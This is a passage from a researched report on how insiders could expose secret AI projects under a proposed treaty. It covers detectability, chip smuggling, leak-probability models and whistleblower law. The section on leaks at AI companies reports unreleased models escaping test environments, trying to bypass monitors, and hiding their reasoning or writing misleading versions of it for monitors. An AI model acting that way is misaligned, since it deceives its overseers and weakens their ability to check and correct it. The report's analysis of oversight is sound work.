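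Rewards also attract people who make things up. Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. This rule is sound for money, but it would leave some honest people unpaid, because an operator can move a small group of chips before inspectors arrive. Asylum is harder to make conditional on confirmation, since a real whistleblower is in danger before anyone has checked the story. Curveball invented his story while seeking asylum in Germany. Governments could reduce the temptation to lie by deciding asylum claims on the danger to the applicant and giving nothing extra for a more alarming account.

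### How visible a data center is

The standard unit for comparing AI hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how detection gets harder as a site shrinks.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
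|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large site with heavy power use |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

A reactor that makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off about as much heat as 190,000 H100s, while a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number uses only as much power as a few hundred H100s. A computer program that searches satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result fits the expectation that sites using less power are harder to detect.

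These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Building a data center underwater would require a conspicuous operation at sea, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). A data center in an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to hide, because the deliveries and staff would attract no attention. An insider would be most useful in that case, because a technician's account, like the photographs of al-Kibar, could show what was inside an unremarkable building.

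### How many chips could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and smaller or unknown owners hold the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

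That limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that house just 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large facilities. A known owner could also help its government hide chips, for example by reporting working ones as scrapped.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lower estimate. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to put their chips in data centers that each can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters think the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000. The scenario's agreement begins in the late 2020s, when the total number of chips would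 be larger. The forecasters calculate that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage.

Chip smuggling provides a real case to compare with these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. A secret project could use these chips, but the smuggling is not evidence that one exists, because the smugglers were hiding the chips from American officials and China's government may know where many of them are.

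### Research on a handful of chips

Finding every large data center would not stop AI research. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these advances with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Researchers could therefore do much of the banned work on hardware that inspectors would have no reason to visit, and Scher considers clusters of 8 effectively undetectable.

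Small experiments have limits, though. Developers report that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and the benefit of some important advances depends on how much computing power a training run uses. A secret team would therefore eventually want a big cluster to test and use its discoveries. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. A hidden one would need builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk. The hardest team to detect is one that only does research and stores its results, because it needs few chips and few people.

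### Staff, records, traces and speed

Iraq's nuclear program employed more than 20,000 people, and South Africa's never had more than 300 at once. AI teams are closer in size to South Africa's. Scher and colleagues counted 168 names on the paper for Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, 470 on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 and 1,135 on Google's report on Gemini 1.5. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a leading model. The three lists of names leave out many people who would know about a secret data center, including construction and maintenance crews.

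The pool of experts is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so intelligence agencies might notice if several dozen disappeared. Millions of people have basic AI skills, which is too many to track.

A secret AI project would leave plenty of records. Scher expects researchers to write down their ideas and experiments, as the designers of the Iraqi and Iranian bombs did. An insider could take far more information by copying code onto a memory card than Mordechai Vanunu could by photographing Dimona over two nights. But the records may be impossible to authenticate, a problem the National Academies identified for electronic records in general. Inspectors could run stolen training code to see whether it worked as the source claimed, but this wouldn't show who had used it or where.

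Inspectors found uranium dust at Varamin 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings, so even years-old testimony about a nuclear site can lead to a physical sample. AI projects leave no comparable trace. If the operator erases the data and removes the chips, inspectors can learn at most that the empty hall once had a lot of power and cooling, so an insider has to speak while the chips are still in place.

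Time is also shorter. The draft treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 arithmetic operations and ban those above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the upper limit in less than two weeks:

2 years × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days

Foreign agencies probably took two to four years to suspect Natanz and al-Kibar. Building and equipping a data center takes much longer than a 12-day training run, so insiders would have more time to expose a project than the run alone suggests. The treaty would require countries to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's Executive Council. But the council would decide by consensus, and its founding members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently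 block an inspection of itself.

### How likely someone is to talk

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. If *N* people know it for *t* years, and each has a probability *p* of revealing it in any one year, then:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

Grimes estimated *p* from known scandals, at about 4 in a million per person per year.

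| People who know | Years | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 86% |

The result depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Fifty thousand people over ten years make 500,000 person-years, which would produce two leaks on average. The chance of no leaks is then about 14 percent. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 84 percent for the last row.

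These numbers can also be used to estimate how much to infer from the absence of a leak. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and ten years pass without a leak. If the project would have involved 50,000 people, the probability falls to about 1.5 percent. If it would have involved 1,000, the probability falls only to 9.6 percent, so the absence of a leak is very weak evidence against a project of that size.

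On Grimes's estimate of *p*, the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, whistleblower programs would be nearly useless against a project of 300 people that lasted two years. For an even chance of a leak, *p* would have to be almost 300 times higher. But the estimate is shaky. It is based only on secrets that came out, which biases it upward. It may still be too low for a treaty that offers insiders a safe channel, asylum and money. And because it is drawn from public scandals, it misses people who talk only to a foreign government, as Chang did for years.

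The model's assumption that people act independently is just as doubtful. Colleagues share the same security service, the same pay and the same beliefs about whether the work is right. Suppose half of all secret projects are so well controlled that nobody ever talks, and *p* is 8 in a million in the other half, so the average is still 4 in a million. Over ten years, a project with 50,000 people has no chance of a leak if it is in the first group and a 98 percent chance if it is in the second. The overall chance is 49 percent, compared with 86 percent if *p* is 4 in a million for every project.

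The formula also treats every year the same, though layoffs or an accident could suddenly give many people a reason to talk. It should count only people who know enough to recognize a violation, since some workers, such as data center cleaners, may not know what the chips are doing.

A leak also has to persuade people, which Hussein Kamel's largely correct statement about Iraq's destroyed weapons mostly failed to do.

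### AI agents in place of staff

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Scher expects that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any human researchers. If 30 people could do the work of 300, the chance of a leak in Grimes's model would fall about tenfold.

Baker and colleagues expect that secret AI projects would still need human leaders, as well as workers to build and maintain data centers. They also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

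AI informants would be a poor substitute for human ones. An AI system in a closed facility can contact inspectors only if the operator leaves it a way to do so. Copies of the same model would also tend to behave alike, so 10,000 copies would not provide 10,000 independent chances of a report.

### The case that human sources will matter more

Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, thinks AI will make human sources more important. In his example in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), a government generates ten fake phone calls for every real one, which makes intercepted calls useless on their own. An insider could identify the real ones. Human sources can also reach information on computers that aren't connected to a network. Many AI workers have mixed feelings about what they are building, which gives recruiters something to appeal to besides money.

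AI would also help fabricators. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent colleagues, documents and a steady supply of believable reports. Convincing photographs and videos used to require the help of an intelligence service, and now anyone can make them. A forger could try to make fake photographs match the windows and ducts visible in satellite images, as the real photographs of al-Kibar did. Investigators will therefore need claims they can check physically. For example, if a treaty set up a register of chips, investigators could compare it with serial numbers a source had copied inside a secret site.

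Real informants also face new dangers. Security services can use AI to search camera footage, even from weeks earlier, for meetings between an official and a foreign agent. Mulligan thinks face-to-face contact will remain more trustworthy than electronic messages but will require much greater care.

He concedes that human intelligence loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets. His main claim is that when every major power has good satellites and interception, a single well-placed person may provide the only advantage. That may well be right for spies, and it is compatible with the worry about shrinking teams. But while an intelligence service can do well with one good source, the parties to a treaty need to know that someone would have spoken up if there were anything to report. They could not assume that if only a few dozen people knew the secret.

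### What a report could set off

The draft treaty would allow a government with "credible evidence" of a serious violation to take what it calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Scher and colleagues describe these actions as a last resort, to be taken only after measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly.

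An insider's report could therefore start a conflict, and a false one might come from a fabricator or a government that wanted a rival attacked. The treaty's normal procedure gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that other governments will wait. The emergency exception is the most dangerous part because it applies when governments have the least time to check a report.

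Evidence of a violation may also be harder to interpret than it was at al-Kibar, where the photographs identified a reactor but not its purpose. A photograph of computer racks would show even less, because the same chips can run ordinary customers' work and, a week later, a banned experiment. Governments would need work logs, code or testimony from someone who knew what the chips were doing.

The threat of force could also keep honest people quiet. An engineer might report a secret data center to inspectors but not to a government that might bomb it with colleagues inside.

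## What is known about leaks from AI developers

Most known leaks from AI companies are about how the companies behave, though a few have revealed technical secrets such as source code. No well-documented leak has exposed an AI project that outsiders did not know existed. The closest case is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which prosecutors and reporters have partly reconstructed. Some AI staff now have legal protection if they report dangers, but it barely covers people who work on classified government projects or who report to a foreign government.

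### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

AI cases are too few to show what makes insiders speak up, so the best evidence comes from other fields. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

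Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the employer and the wrongdoing. Beri left fields open where the evidence was unclear, so many results are ranges. For example, 13 of the 30 people feared retaliation, 5 did not, and the evidence was unclear for 12, so the share who feared retaliation is between 43 and 83 percent.

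| Factor | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| **Motives** | |
| Moral concern | At least 87% |
| A grudge | 33–63% |
| Money | 27% |
| **Deterrents** | |
| Social pressure | 47–77% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 17–60% |

Many people had mixed motives, as Chang Hsien-yi may have. The figure for money is weak evidence about whether rewards would work, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have led to a payment. Fear of retaliation was realistic, since employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases and at least four people received death threats.

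At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. Half reported internally first, but at least 83 percent eventually reported outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A year is fairly quick for a fraud that lasts three years, as was typical in the sample, but a hidden AI training run could be over in weeks.

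Beri and Baker studied only people whose reports succeeded, so they cannot show why others stayed silent. The people they studied overcame the deterrents in the table, which may be much stronger for those who said nothing. The sample also favors famous and American cases, which probably explains why only four people sought anonymity. With only 30 cases, an observed share of 27 percent is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14 to 44 percent.

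Beri and Baker recommend rewards, anonymous reporting and an advice service for AI staff. They accept that rewards attract false tips but think these do little harm if investigators reject them. If false tips often succeeded, companies would expect fines whatever they did and would have less reason to obey the law. But rejecting false tips takes a lot of work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

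### OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was making departing staff choose between equity they had already earned and the right to criticize the company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the exit agreements would have barred criticism for life, even if it was based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the terms.

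This is about as good as insider evidence gets, because Kokotajlo knew the terms firsthand, he stood to lose money by refusing them, and the company confirmed that they existed. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

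In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document whose rules for the company's chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing them. The document showed what staff had approved, but not how often chatbots had behaved that way.

Retaliation is much harder to establish from outside. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove otherwise, and that coworkers will draw their own conclusions. They favor stronger protection. Koch founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

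### The anonymous account of Huawei's models

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI compared the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a new Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, with those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* reports that the group found a correlation of 0.927, while correlations between similar models do not usually exceed 0.7. This suggested that Huawei had not trained its model independently. Huawei said it had drawn on open-source code, as is common in the industry, but denied that it had built the model by further training another company's.

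An anonymous author who claimed to work for Huawei then published a more damaging account, alleging that a unit called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken the weights of other companies' models, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and presented the results as Huawei's own. Meanwhile, the author wrote, another team was struggling to train models from scratch on Huawei's chips.

Readers could not check the author's job, and the author had only "heard from colleagues" how the lab disguised the Qwen weights. The author also complained that the lab faced fewer constraints than the team working from scratch, so resentment may have biased the account.

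The account only weakly corroborates the Qwen comparison, because whoever wrote it could have read about that comparison first. The DeepSeek allegation is more useful. If it is true, Huawei's model with 718 billion parameters should resemble DeepSeek-V3, and anyone with both sets of weights could test this. Published weights can therefore help outsiders check an AI leak, much as uranium particles helped to check the Tehran archive.

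The author alleged that Huawei had exaggerated its abilities, which is the opposite of hiding them, but also wrote that the other team had eventually succeeded in training large models on Huawei's chips. That claim would interest any government trying to limit China's AI development through export controls.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and outlined a plan to give defenders early access.

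Two outside security researchers examined the files. Nolan writes that they had located the material separately, while Quartz credits Nolan with finding it. The discrepancy matters little because Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and blamed human error for the leak. The draft was less reliable evidence of the model's capabilities, since it was the company's own announcement and not a set of test results. The leak was closer to a premature announcement than to the exposure of a hidden project, because Anthropic was already testing the model with customers and preparing to publicize it.

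Days later the company accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). The leak exposed a technical secret and was probably more useful to competitors than to regulators.

Later disclosures came from people. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources on investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents included models escaping test environments and trying to bypass monitors. The total number of incidents included failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior. Most incidents were not known to have caused real harm.

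The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. Anthropic had published a 1.5 percent rate of escape attempts in one adversarial test environment. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce about 10,000 incidents, and the sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more. OpenAI had just disclosed several similar incidents and paused training of its most capable models, which corroborates the kind of problem the sources described but not the total.

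In November, more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful models could be released safely. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors.

The public already knew that stronger models existed, because an unreleased version of Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The sources mainly added evidence that staff were alarmed. Employees are well placed to report what their colleagues believe, but two dozen of them may all be relying on the same few internal tests. The sources also disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping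 a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

A named person may have had more political effect than these anonymous ones. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned.

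### Reconstructing chip smuggling

Investigators have had to infer the size of large-scale chip smuggling from fragmentary evidence. Epoch AI examined both the supplying and receiving ends of the trade and estimated that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025.

Epoch AI counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations of chip exports, with two cases accounting for nearly 90 percent. In one, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment says that most of the servers went to China, though it explicitly accounts for only $510 million worth.

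The other case resembles the accounting that revealed missing uranium in Iran. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining processors, roughly 50,000, may be in China or at unrecorded locations elsewhere. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

Epoch AI then had to guess what share of the smuggling investigators had detected. Its middle estimate was about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The arithmetic is roughly:

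total smuggled = detected chips that reached China ÷ share detected

If 130,000 detected chips reached China, the total is 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.3 million at 10 percent, and about 160,000 at 80 percent. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the assumed detection rate, which no one can determine from indictments.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters could find dealers because selling these chips is legal inside China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 and spoke to 25 of them. This method gave a middle estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export side.

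The two results agree fairly well, but they are only partly independent. Some of the same chips may appear in both, and the ranges are so wide that they would probably overlap anyway. Two earlier estimates by other analysts are also close to Epoch AI's, but one of them built on the other, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from the same work.

A secret state laboratory would be harder to reconstruct than a chip-smuggling network. Smugglers have to find customers, and dealers in China can talk about their business without breaking the law. A government could buy chips once, through a few trusted people, without advertising.

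### Who has legal protection

No general US law protects private-sector whistleblowers. AI staff depend mainly on state law, and most of the leading American developers are based in California.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labor law | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, or managers and investigators at the company |
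| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or responsible colleague |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Channels that include the EU's AI Office |
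| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI employees, and contractors in one version | Dangers to public health, safety or national security, even if legal | Managers or the government |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting such risks. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An employee who knew that a company was lying about an unreleased model could therefore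 report a breach of the law.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that "covered employee" could mean most people who work on security or only a small safety team. The act leaves out contractors, though they often test models for dangers. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which may be a better deterrent.

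Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Other changes broadened the protections by lowering the draft's threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and adding a specific mention of contracts.

SB 53 also covers only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is 100 times the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training, so a small secret project could break such a treaty without falling under the California law.

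The European AI Office accepts reports through a secure inbox, where people can answer questions anonymously, PPC Land reports. The eucrim article *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. The office started enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Contractors and suppliers can also use the inbox, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that protection depends on having a contract under EU law.

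Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of August, neither had become law. The proposal would let staff report a "substantial and specific" danger without showing that anyone had broken the law, and does not set a threshold of 50 deaths.

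China has no comprehensive whistleblower law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report unlawful services to the authorities but set out no protections for developers' staff. Its counter-espionage law, broadened the same year, can apply to unclassified data that bears on national security. Whoever wrote the Huawei account had good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Classified projects and foreign governments

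These laws give the least protection to the people best placed to expose a secret state project. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an engineer at an AI company doing classified work for the Pentagon might have no protection under it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

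Staff of American intelligence agencies can take classified concerns to inspectors general or congressional committees. These channels may work when officials have broken their own government's rules. They would be far less useful if the government had approved a project that violated an agreement with another country, because every authorized recipient works for the same state.

Telling a foreign government is riskier still. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret only if they do so in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, and solely to report a suspected violation of law. A Californian who sent a confidential test result to the EU's AI Office would apparently not be covered. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that American regulators also accept tips from abroad, although they have little power to protect the people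 who send them.

Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it uses for informants. That would help people who have left their country or can leave. Almost any government would consider someone a spy if they stayed in place and reported to a foreign intelligence service, as Chang did. The draft treaty proposes asylum to fill this gap.

### Trade secrets and possible compromises

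Supporters of wider protection argue that the most serious AI risks may not break any law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters say an employee who warned the government about this should not have to identify a statute the company had broken, or work out whether the danger would kill more or fewer than 50 people.

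Companies can legitimately object to unlimited protection for whistleblowers. If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could hire an engineer with access to a rival's weights and call the theft whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

As a compromise, the institute proposes protecting a wide range of reports but, if trade secrets are a concern, only when they go to a designated government office that can keep them secure. The law would also override any nondisclosure agreement that forbade such reports. The IAEA similarly let only cleared staff see the weapon designs in the Tehran archive. Lawmakers could reduce the risk further by protecting accounts of tests and decisions while still treating the copying of model weights as theft. OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot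 rules became public without anyone leaking a model.

A secure office may not act on the reports it receives. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal agency has established authority over such dangers. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. If the law protected only confidential reports, staff whose warnings went unanswered would have no safe way to tell the press, even though press coverage made OpenAI drop its exit agreements.
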